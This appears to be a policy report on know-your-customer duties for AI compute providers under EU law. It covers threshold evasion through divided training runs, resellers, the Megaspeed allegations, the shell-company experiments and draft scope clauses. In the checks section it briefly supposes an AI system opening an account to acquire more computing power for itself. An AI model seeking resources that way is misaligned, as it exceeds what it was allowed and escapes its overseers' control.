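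The method also relies on the parts of a run exchanging a lot of data, because a provider can measure that traffic without reading it. Newer training methods need far less traffic. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in 2024, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). According to the paper, divided runs are much more feasible than before, but it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try one. INTELLECT-1 was also small, with 10 billion parameters and about a trillion training tokens. Training it took around 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than one percent of the AI Act's threshold.

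Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently and a developer combined them at the end. Nobody seems to have shown that this works at frontier scale. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends other defences, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Another option comes from banking, where US law makes it a crime to divide transactions to avoid a report. A similar offence for computing wouldn't reveal a divided training run, but it would make the plan riskier for the employees who carry it out.

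### When less of the capability comes from training compute

Training thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more computation are generally more capable. Training computation was a better guide to capability when nearly all of it went into pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now get large improvements from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers. They also let the finished model reason for longer before it answers, which increases inference computation rather than training computation.

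OpenAI's o1 did much better than its earlier GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the reasoning training behind this improvement probably took less than 10 percent of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o. Using that computation for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. Two models trained with nearly the same total computation can therefore have very different capabilities.

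*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, the revoked US order of 2023 and the UK's emerging approach, and finds that none of their thresholds covers inference, the computation a model uses when answering. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it used enough computation at inference. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but more computation at inference can make up for less in training.

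Defenders of thresholds have a fairly good reply for the most capable models, which is that reinforcement learning works best on a model that is already strong. Erben and colleagues also observe that developers still spend most of their training computation on pre-training. Even DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, used only about 20 percent of its training computation for the later stages. The AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened.

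This problem affects a duty on compute providers less than a duty on developers. A developer has to decide which computation counts toward a particular model, while a provider only has to add up what the customer used, whether for pre-training, reinforcement learning or failed experiments. If the duty counts all use, it also covers a company that rents a huge cluster only for inference. But classifying use as training or inference may become less reliable. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

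Smaller training runs remain a gap. A customer could download a strong open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and train it further on 1,000 H100s for a month, using about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. A threshold low enough to cover this customer would also cover a great many harmless companies, and removing a model's safeguards can take far less computation than 10^24 FLOP.

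Ansari points out that customer checks are harder for inference, because requests arrive in huge numbers and software often generates them. This mainly affects a duty to identify everyone who uses a model. A compute provider would only have to identify its own customer, the company that rents the cluster, even though that company may have millions of users.

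## What should a provider verify, and how well do such checks work?

A compute provider can usually confirm that a customer is a real company and find out who runs it. Owners who want to stay hidden are harder to identify, and the provider mostly has to rely on what the customer says about how it will use the computing power. In finance, where such duties have existed for a long time, many firms skip the checks when they expect no penalty. Large clusters have far fewer customers than banks do, so an authority could supervise these checks more closely, but a reseller can still hide the real user.

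### Checking a start-up that rents 2,000 chips

Egan and Heim give the most detailed list of checks. Suppose a start-up in Lyon wants to rent 2,000 Nvidia B200s for three months at €4 per chip-hour, a contract worth about €17.5 million. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP over the three months and would pass the AI Act's threshold after about 65 days.

The provider would first collect the start-up's proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number and articles of association, and a list of its directors, senior managers and board members. The start-up has probably given its bank most of this already. Egan and Heim also want providers to confirm that the customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly to stop an AI system from opening an account to acquire more computing power for itself.

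Next, the provider would check these details against government registers. The French company register would show that the start-up exists and who its directors are, but not whether the person placing the order works there. To catch an impostor using a real company's name, the provider could phone the company on a number it had found independently, or require payment from the company's own bank account.

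Checking ownership takes more work. Suppose two founders each own 30 percent of a start-up, a Luxembourg investment fund owns 25 percent, and small investors own the rest. The provider would record the founders' dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. But an investor who supplied half of the fund's money would indirectly own only 12.5 percent of the start-up, below the 25 percent in the definition that Egan and Heim use. Unless that investor also had substantial control, the provider could carry out its checks correctly without learning who the investor was.

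The provider would also ask for a general statement of purpose, such as "training a language model for legal documents". It can check this only roughly, so the statement is probably most useful if the provider later finds that the customer lied, because it can then end the contract without proving that the model is dangerous.

Egan and Heim would also have US providers check customers' names against the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. A French provider would need to check the EU's sanctions lists too. A search for the start-up's own name can miss a listed parent company. In September 2025 the US extended its controls to companies in which listed entities together own at least 50 percent. This rule would cover the start-up if two listed companies each held a quarter of it, even though a search for the start-up's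 name would find nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later suspended the rule until 9 November 2026.

The government would also define a high-risk profile. Some of the signs Egan and Heim suggest are fairly concrete, such as funding from an unclear source or an order for much more compute than today's leading models need. Others, such as a board with "significant ties" to a country of concern, are vague. A provider worried about fines might turn away any company with a Chinese-born director, which in the EU could be unlawful ethnic discrimination.

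If the start-up signed a fixed contract, the provider could finish these checks before the first day. If it bought by the hour, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which the start-up would reach after about 32 and 52 days. A provider that still hadn't completed the checks on day 65 would have to cut off access. The start-up's owners could also change during the three months. The monitoring Egan and Heim propose mainly covers contracts and usage, so the provider could miss a new investor.

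The provider would keep records of refusals as well as sales, which would help an authority spot a customer who tries one provider after another. The provider would report the start-up only if it matched the high-risk profile. This fits poorly with one of Egan and Heim's aims, showing the government who is working at the frontier. A short notice about every customer above the threshold would serve that aim better, but it would also create government records on many harmless companies.

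Finally, the authority could direct the provider to pause or end the service. Developers save their progress regularly, so a pause would not necessarily destroy the model, but 2,000 idle chips would cost about €192,000 a day. The law would have to specify who pays if the suspicion is wrong.

The US measures described earlier keep some of these steps and drop others.

| Step | Egan and Heim | 2024 US proposal | California's SB 1047 | US chip rule, November 2026 |
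| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the customer | Yes | Foreign customers | Yes | Supplier asks about the data centre's customers |
| Verify | Government registers | Documents or other methods | Before repeated large-scale use | No set method |
| Find owners | Control or 25 percent | Control or 25 percent | No | Any ownership or control from restricted countries |
| Ask the purpose | Yes | No | Yes | Only in special cases |
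| Screen | Lists and risk profile | Special measures against some customers | No | Restricted countries |
| Repeat | Monitors usage | Periodically | At each large-scale use | When the use changes |
| Keep records | Yes, no set period | Two years after closure | Seven years | Yes |
| Report | High-risk customers | Large training runs by foreign customers | On request | Licence applications and some reports |
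| Refuse or suspend | Yes | Under the provider's own procedures | Must be able to shut down | No access above the limit without a licence |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adding checks on the hardware, including a global chip registry, a record of who has held each chip, and checks on its location after sale. These would help uncover providers that nobody knows have the chips, which customer checks can't do.

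### Who answers for a reseller's customers?

All these steps concern the company that signs the contract, which may be a reseller rather than the company using the chips. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate "sublessors" where relevant, but they don't work out who is responsible if the reseller's answers are false.

The law could make the hardware's owner check every end user, but resellers don't want to reveal their customers to a supplier. The 2024 US proposal would instead make providers ensure that their foreign resellers do the checks. Similarly, EU anti-money-laundering law lets a bank rely on another regulated firm's customer checks, but the bank remains responsible if they are inadequate.

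The data centre operator that owns the hardware can also notice large users. Suppose a reseller leases 2,500 chips from the operator and divides them among 50 customers. The operator would see many separate workloads, none near the threshold. If the Lyon start-up took 2,000 of the chips instead, the operator could notice a single large workload and ask the reseller who the customer was.

It seems reasonable to make the reseller responsible for verifying the customer's identity, because the reseller has the contract with the customer and can cut off access. The data centre would be responsible for spotting large workloads and for suspending a reseller that refused to explain them. This division of duties works less well with each additional reseller, so contracts should probably ban further resale without the data centre's consent.

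In principle, the November 2026 chip rule also covers access that a restricted company gets indirectly through intermediaries, as the National Law Review notes. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes the contractual customer from whoever ultimately benefits. The Lyon start-up might be entirely French-owned but have a company in Shanghai as its only client, so the provider would need to ask who the model was for as well as what it did.

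### Megaspeed and other intermediaries

Chinese organisations have used intermediaries to reach advanced chips, sometimes openly. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000 for access, through a Chinese reseller, to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

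Amazon's direct customer was the reseller, and the chip seller's direct customer was the Indonesian company, so checking only direct customers would have missed the university and INF Tech. These reports aren't evidence that compulsory checks failed, because renting chips remotely was generally lawful at the time.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power, faces much more serious allegations. US authorities suspect it of helping to move chips to China. They confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the allegations remain unproven.

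Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which recorded $13.3 billion in deals for export-controlled Nvidia hardware. Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), the documents don't identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely. They also don't show hardware reaching China.

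Checking who owned Megaspeed might have raised no alarm. Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computing equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations.

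Apex's link to Alibaba was not hard to find, since Singapore's company records list Alibaba Group as Apex's ultimate holding company. A supplier that asked who Megaspeed's main customers were and who financed its purchases could have found the connection with Alibaba, even if all of Megaspeed's shareholders were outside China. This supports Egan and Heim's idea of treating unclear funding as a warning sign, and suggests that providers should also ask about large loans and deposits.

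Identifying a customer as risky didn't necessarily stop the supply either. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month US agents inspected the company. Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The New York Times reported large shipments to the Malaysian subsidiary for eight months after the listing, while Nvidia said in its defence that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed (both relayed by Tom's Hardware, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). If the reports are right, either the list didn't cover the whole corporate group or somebody made an exception.

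The US government blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026, and Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). An authority could compare those figures with what operators declare about their customers. That seems more useful than collecting another form from the operator, which may be hiding something.

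### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to identify the real owners. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* (2012) tested whether they do. The researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for companies that could not be traced to the sender. They used 21 fictitious identities, as Sharman recounts in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some resembled ordinary consultants, and others corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

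In 48 percent of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Some firms might have demanded documents later, before forming the company, so these figures may slightly overstate the problem. Compliance was still poor for a rule whose purpose is to make companies traceable.

The researchers varied the emails at random to see what changed the firms' behaviour. Mentioning international law had no significant effect. Firms complied less when the client offered to pay a premium. They replied less often to clients who posed a corruption risk, but they also complied less when dealing with these clients. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, called this last result alarming.

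*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. It found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries.

Estimates suggest that anti-money-laundering rules stop only a small share of criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. Europol estimated that EU states finally confiscated 1.1 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. Pol (2020) argued in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

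All these figures depend on rough guesses about how much criminal money there is. Seizure figures also leave out crimes that people gave up on because they couldn't hide the proceeds, and no one has a good estimate of those. It is fair to conclude that the rules catch little of the money, but not that they achieve nothing.

### What carries over to computing

The market for large clusters differs from the one in the experiment. A firm that sells shell companies can deal with thousands of strangers by email and may never hear from them again. The Lyon start-up's provider has a €17.5 million contract, three months of contact with the customer and a commercial reason to make sure it gets paid. It can also monitor how much computing power the start-up uses, whereas a bank often loses track of a transfer once it leaves the account.

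The small number of customers helps the authority too. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could run spot checks on the companies themselves, which might be manageable for a few hundred clusters, though it would be unworkable for every bank account. The authority could also send fictitious customers to providers, as the researchers did. But a provider would soon want a deposit or proof of funds for such a large order, so the fictitious customer would need a convincing bank balance.

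The effect of the premium probably carries over. A GPU company with heavy debts and idle chips may not look closely at a customer who offers to pay in advance. If it expects no inspections, a written duty may change its behaviour about as little as a reminder of international law changed the behaviour of the incorporation firms. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial fines for deliberate violations and suggest rewards for employees who report them.

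The financial estimates are less relevant because they measure how much money authorities recover, while a duty on compute providers would mainly help an authority learn who is training large models. It could do that well even if authorities never seized a chip. But a state-backed developer with time and good lawyers is harder to catch than most launderers, and missing one such customer could matter more than missing many suspicious bank transfers.

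### Privacy, secrecy and cost in the EU

If EU or member-state law required the checks, providers would have a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation to handle owners' personal details. The US chip rule doesn't provide that basis, because the legal obligation must come from EU or member-state law. A European data-centre operator answering a US supplier's questions therefore needs another basis, such as its legitimate interests.

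An EU law would also have to limit the data collected to what the checks need, and Egan and Heim's list is long. A date of birth helps distinguish two people with the same name, but it is less clear why a provider needs every owner's home address and place of birth. A provider could inspect a passport and record the check without keeping a copy. It could also delete the file after a fixed period, which EU anti-money-laundering law generally sets at five years after the customer leaves.

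Finding owners became harder in November 2022, when the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public. In *WM and Sovim v Luxembourg Business Registers*, the Court held that letting anyone look up an owner's name, nationality, month of birth and stake seriously interfered with privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering.

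The ruling left authorities and banks the access they need for their own checks, so it doesn't prevent a law from requiring compute providers to identify owners. In practice, though, providers could struggle to check who the owners are, because they aren't banks and a 2024 directive opens the registers mainly to people with a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering and related crimes. A law on compute customers would need to give providers access explicitly or have an authority confirm the owners for them. Otherwise, providers would depend heavily on what customers chose to send.

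Trade secrets are a worry more specific to AI companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also develop models, so a start-up may not want to tell them what it is building. But the provider already knows the size and dates of the order, which reveal a lot, and a one-sentence statement of purpose adds little. The start-up couldn't use the EU's Trade Secrets Directive to refuse information that a know-your-customer law requires, but that law could bar the provider's model developers from seeing it. The start-up could send anything more sensitive directly to the authority.

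The full check need not be a heavy burden for small providers. A customer renting B200s at €4 per GPU-hour would spend about €12 million to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the provider had just one such customer a year and spent €100,000 on staff and software to check it, the check would cost less than 1 percent of the contract.

Egan and Heim suggest basic identification for all customers and a full investigation only above the threshold. For small providers, the basic identification could cost more than the investigations, because a company with 5,000 customers who each rent a chip or two by credit card would have to identify all of them. Exempting customers who never rent more than a few dozen chips would remove most of this work, but someone could then avoid identification by opening many small accounts.

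Egan and Heim warn that a duty adopted only by the United States could send customers abroad, and a European duty might do the same. The Lyon start-up has a three-month contract and could probably take its next one to Texas. It seems unlikely to move just to avoid a few days of questions, since price and chip supply matter much more. A duty that took weeks or required detailed training plans would give it a stronger reason to leave.

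Customers with something to hide would have the strongest reason to go elsewhere, and the EU can't do much about that alone. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists countries with weak safeguards, so that banks elsewhere know which customers to check more closely. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for computing. Until one exists, a European provider has no agreed way to judge whether a reseller in another country has really checked its customers.

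## How could EU law word the scope of such a duty?

The wording that best fits large clusters defines the service by the customer's freedom to run its own software, as the 2024 US proposal did. This would cover reserved clusters, bare metal and public supercomputers, which the NIS2 definition may miss. It would also cover very small hosting companies, so the law would need a computing threshold too. EU lawmakers could add such a clause to the Cloud and AI Development Act, which they are negotiating now, but nobody influential in the EU seems to have asked for one.

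### Six possible clauses

A scope clause determines which providers the duty covers, while a separate threshold, such as the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, would determine which of their customers need a full check. The sample texts below are illustrations, and no institution has proposed them.

| Clause | Illustrative text |
| --- | --- |
| Plain NIS2 | "This Article applies to cloud computing services as defined in Article 6(30) of Directive (EU) 2022/2555." |
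| Clarified NIS2 | "This Article applies to cloud computing services as defined in Article 6(30) of Directive (EU) 2022/2555, and a service does not fall outside that definition because the provider sets quotas, reserves capacity for a fixed period, or approves customers or orders in advance." |
| Data Act | "This Article applies to data processing services as defined in Article 2(8) of Regulation (EU) 2023/2854." |
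| Own software | "This Article applies to any legal person that gives another person the use of processors on which the user can run software of its own choice, whatever the price, ordering method or length of contract." |
| Cluster | "This Article applies to any legal person that gives another person the use of machines that are linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and can together perform at least 3 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision." |
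| Data centre | "This Article applies to data centre operators, which shall identify every person to which they supply space or computing capacity." |

The Cloud and AI Development Act would produce the plain NIS2 clause by default, because the European Commission's proposal adopts the NIS2 definition unchanged. The cluster clause takes its form from California's SB 1047 but sets a much lower speed threshold. About 3,000 H100s would meet that threshold and could perform 10^25 FLOP in roughly three months.

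NIS2's size limit is in a different article from its definition of a cloud computing service, so copying the definition doesn't copy the limit. The proposed Act defines a cloud provider simply as a legal entity that provides a cloud computing service. Both clauses that use the NIS2 definition would therefore bind a ten-person GPU company that is too small for NIS2, but they would also bind a two-person web host.

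### The eight cases under each clause

In the table, "if large" means that the cluster must meet the thresholds for speed and networking. "Own building" means that the clause works only if the compute provider also runs the data centre, because a separate data centre operator knows the provider but not the provider's customers.

| Case | Plain NIS2 | Clarified NIS2 | Data Act | Own software | Cluster | Data centre |
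| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-demand instances within the default quota | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If large | Own building |
| Quota raised automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If large | Own building |
| Quota raised by staff | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Yes | If large | Own building |
| Reserved cluster that the customer runs itself | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | If large | Own building |
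| Single-tenant bare-metal cluster | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful | Yes | If large | Own building |
| Colocation | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public supercomputer with reviewed allocations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | If large | Yes |
| Reseller or marketplace | Often only the reseller | Reseller and hardware owner | Often only the reseller | Reseller and hardware owner | Both, if large | Not the reseller's customers |

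Under the clarified NIS2 clause, a service is still covered when staff raise quotas, while the plain clause leaves that question to the courts. The clarification also stops a provider from escaping the duty by carrying out the review that the duty requires. Lawmakers can't assume that everyone will read "on-demand" broadly. A November 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service on the European Commission's proposal explains cloud computing with an ENISA definition that includes "self-service provisioning".

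However, if lawmakers added this clarification only for customer checks, a provider could argue that everywhere else, including in NIS2, the same definition excludes services that have quotas or require prior approval. A recital stating that the clarification only confirms the existing meaning would weaken that argument.

The Data Act's definition allows a little interaction with the provider, so a service whose staff approve quotas probably qualifies. The definition fits dedicated hardware less well than the one in NIS2, because it requires a "shared" pool of resources rather than a "shareable" one. The owner of a single-tenant cluster could argue that the cluster is not shared and so falls outside the definition. But Article 31 of the Data Act exempts services largely custom-built for one customer from some of the rules on switching providers, and this exemption would be unnecessary if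 the definition already excluded such services.

Doubts about reserved clusters matter because the largest customers rent this way. Long-term deals now run for four or five years and often cover 50 to 100 megawatts, according to *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, a brief by the US think tank ICLE that draws mainly on the research firm SemiAnalysis. Fifty megawatts would power about 38,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling. The own-software clause covers these deals without any argument about elasticity. The clarified NIS2 clause probably covers them too, but a provider that built a site for one developer could still argue that the site lacks elasticity for reasons other than the reservation.

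ICLE also says that large cloud companies often rent capacity from a specialist GPU company and resell it to an AI developer. The own-software clause would bind both companies, each for its own customer. Under the plain NIS2 clause, the GPU company could argue that its single negotiated contract isn't a cloud service. A marketplace that only introduces buyers to sellers doesn't give anyone the use of a processor, so the own-software clause would bind the seller instead.

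The NIS2 and Data Act clauses fit public supercomputers poorly, mostly because researchers often pay nothing to use them. The own-software clause applies whether or not users pay. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, would also meet the cluster limits, though it would have fallen well short of those in SB 1047. Public supercomputing centres already review applicants, so the law could accept that review as the customer check.

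Only the data centre clause covers colocation. The building's operator can name the tenant and measure its electricity use, but probably doesn't know who else uses the machines. Requiring operators to report any tenant whose equipment draws more than a set amount of power would suit colocation better than a full customer check. EU energy law already requires data centres to report on their energy performance once their installed computing equipment needs 500 kilowatts, enough to power about 380 H100s.

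None of the six clauses covers a company that trains on its own chips in its own building, because it has no customer to check. If the company moved its data centres to a sister company, the own-software clause would apply, since one legal person would be supplying another. Otherwise the AI Act's notification duty is the better tool, because it falls on the developer.

### Small hosts and ordinary business software

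The NIS2 and Data Act definitions also cover finished applications such as webmail and payroll software. This does little harm if the duty applies only above a high computing threshold, because no payroll customer uses 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold alone could also cover heavy users of AI models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a business using a model the size of Llama 3 would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 12 trillion tokens. Few businesses would use that much, but those that did would otherwise face a check designed for developers, even though they hadn't trained a model. The own-software clause excludes them because customers who only send prompts to a model can't run their own software on the chips.

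The own-software clause covers a company that rents out virtual servers for €5 a month. Such a company would never have to carry out a full check, and if the law exempted customers who rent only a few dozen chips, most small hosts would not have to do the basic identification either.

The cluster clause leaves small hosts out entirely, but its numbers would soon be outdated. About 1,300 B200s already match the speed of 3,000 H100s, so the clause would cover smaller and smaller companies as chips improved. It is also easier to evade. A provider could put 2,500 H100s in each of two halls, link the halls with a slow connection, and claim to have two clusters under the limit. A developer whose training methods send little data between the halls might accept that arrangement.

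A broad scope with a high threshold seems better than a narrow scope, because a mistake in the threshold is easier to correct. If the law let the Commission update technical figures, as the AI Act does, the Commission could raise a threshold that turned out too low. But Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new law to cover reserved clusters if the definition left them out.

### Which law could contain it?

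| EU law | Treaty basis | Likely supervisor | Providers outside the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Article 114 (internal market) | National authorities that recognise assurance levels | Would need a new rule |
| NIS2 | Article 114 | Cybersecurity authority of the provider's main establishment | Must appoint a representative if they serve the EU |
| AI Act | Mainly Article 114 | The Commission's AI Office | Reachable through developers |
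| Dual-Use Regulation | Article 207 (trade) | National export-licensing authorities | Mostly out of reach |

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. It does not give the EU a general power to regulate, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising partly for that reason. The EU can act before national rules diverge, but only if divergence is likely. No member state seems to be planning customer checks for computing power, so the claim that divergence is likely is the weakest part of the legal case.

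Two precedents would help to justify basing the duty on Article 114, the EU's power to harmonise internal-market rules. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which sets rules for how banks identify customers, rests on that article. In *Ireland v Parliament and Council* (2009), the Court accepted an internal-market basis for a directive that required telecoms companies to keep customer data for criminal investigations, because the directive governed what companies had to do, not how the police used the data. But several member states already had conflicting rules, and in 2014 the Court struck the directive down for interfering too much with privacy. A compute duty that collected a few facts about a few hundred companies would be far easier to defend than one that identified every cloud user.

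The European Commission bases its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act on Article 114 and on Article 173(3), which concerns industrial competitiveness. Article 173(3) cannot be used to harmonise national laws, so a customer check would depend on Article 114.

National authorities under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would mostly know about providers that volunteer for an assurance level. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) explains that a provider applies for a level in the country where it is established, but doesn't need one to operate. Even the lowest level requires an establishment in the EU. A know-your-customer duty would therefore need its own register of providers, or access to ENISA's, and a rule for providers with no establishment in the EU.

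There is also little evidence to support such a duty. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposed Act, uses "cloud and AI computing services" to mean computing resources for running AI systems, not for training them. Parliament and the Council can assess the impact of their own substantial amendments, and they would probably need to do so if they added this duty.

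There is still time to amend the proposal. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on 11 November 2026. It isn't the Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The committees were due to discuss it on 1 December, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. Before the proposal came out, ICLE reported that the target for adoption was late 2027.

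*European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, explains that the negotiators want one European interpretation of the rules instead of 27 national ones. That would help a customer check by making it harder for two countries to classify the same cluster differently. The negotiators would also make private companies in critical sectors assess whether particular activities need a more protected cloud service, while leaving the companies' other activities alone. Drafting a customer check activity by activity could weaken it, because it might apply only to a provider's self-service cloud and leave out the large leases the provider negotiates.

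The duty could also be added to NIS2 through the January 2026 amendments. This has practical advantages because NIS2 already has a register, supervisors, a rule for non-EU providers and a customer-identification duty for domain names. The new duty could go in an article beside that one. But each member state would have to write it into its own law, and cybersecurity authorities would have to supervise something that often has no connection to a cyberattack. The duty could also end up with the plain NIS2 definition of cloud services by default, so it would need the clarification or a separate definition.

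The AI Act fits the purpose best, because the AI Office already receives notifications of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and could compare them with what compute providers report. But the European Commission says the Act works "without addressing computing", so lawmakers would have to add compute providers as a new category of regulated company. They could reach providers outside the EU indirectly by requiring developers who sell models in the EU to name the companies that hosted their training, but this would miss developers that never enter the EU market. The Act's first full review is due by August 2029, so this route could also be slow unless the Commission proposed an amendment earlier.

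The EU could add remote access to advanced chips to the export controls in its Dual-Use Regulation, which already cover brokering and some technical assistance. Article 207 TFEU gives the EU exclusive power over trade policy, so it wouldn't need to show that national rules were diverging. National authorities would issue the licences. But an export rule would naturally cover only customers outside the EU. A Lyon start-up renting chips in Frankfurt would need no licence, however large its training run. This route therefore suits a European version of the November 2026 chip rule better than a duty to find out who is training large models.

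### National security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". This limits how the EU could use customer information more than whether it could require providers to collect it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a state requires private telecoms companies to keep data for national security. By the same logic, an EU law could require a compute provider to identify its customers and report them to a civilian authority, but it couldn't order a member state's intelligence service to investigate a customer or oblige a government to reveal what its defence ministry is training.

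A compute law would probably contain defence and security exceptions similar to those in NIS2 and the AI Act. NIS2 lets member states exempt companies that work on defence or national security, and doesn't require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm a state's essential security interests. The AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. To keep such exceptions from becoming a loophole, a compute law could exempt particular contracts rather than whole providers, so that a company with one defence client would still have to check its other customers.

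Member states keep more control under the Dual-Use Regulation. Their governments decide on individual licences and can add national controls for public security. But those controls apply to exports of goods, software and technology, so a government that wanted to control chip rentals would need another legal basis.

### Who in the EU has called for or opposed customer checks?

No influential group seems to have campaigned for or against a general duty. The European Commission received 436 responses to its public consultation before proposing the Act and held more than 100 meetings with individual stakeholders. Neither its summary of that consultation nor its article-by-article explanation of the proposal mentions customer checks. TechUK's and Matheson's accounts of the Parliament's draft report don't mention them either.

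The public debate is about who owns the provider. ICLE reports that 25 chief executives of European cloud companies, coordinated by the trade association CISPE, asked for tests of ownership and "effective control" and for a reserved share of public contracts. France took a similar position, while the Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands reportedly preferred risk-based measures. ICLE itself opposes excluding foreign providers. According to the Parliament's briefing, several EU stakeholders support the European Commission's proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. These positions are weak evidence of what the same groups would think of a duty to check customers.

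Researchers have come closest to asking for such a duty in EU law. In 2023, Egan and Heim considered how the EU might receive a US scheme. They expected European governments to hesitate, because those governments were still negotiating the AI Act and might not want to discuss further restrictions. But they thought that once the Act passed, customer checks could strengthen its focus on safety. Their case is somewhat stronger now, because the final Act has requirements based on computing power and the draft they considered had none. They also saw the Netherlands as a likely partner, since it had already shown it was willing to align with US efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading to China. Erben and colleagues suggested customer checks as a way to find undeclared training runs, but neither group drafted a law.

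Such a duty has met no opposition, probably because there is no proposal for one. European hosting companies would probably object to a broad clause without a threshold, as American trade groups did once the Commerce Department published a text.

Supporters of European digital sovereignty might worry that foreign authorities could demand the records providers collect. In 2024 an Ontario court upheld an order for the French company OVHcloud to hand over subscriber data stored in France, Britain and Australia, according to ICLE, and OVHcloud's appeal was still undecided in early 2026. Foreign authorities would be at least as interested in records of who owns each large AI customer in Europe.
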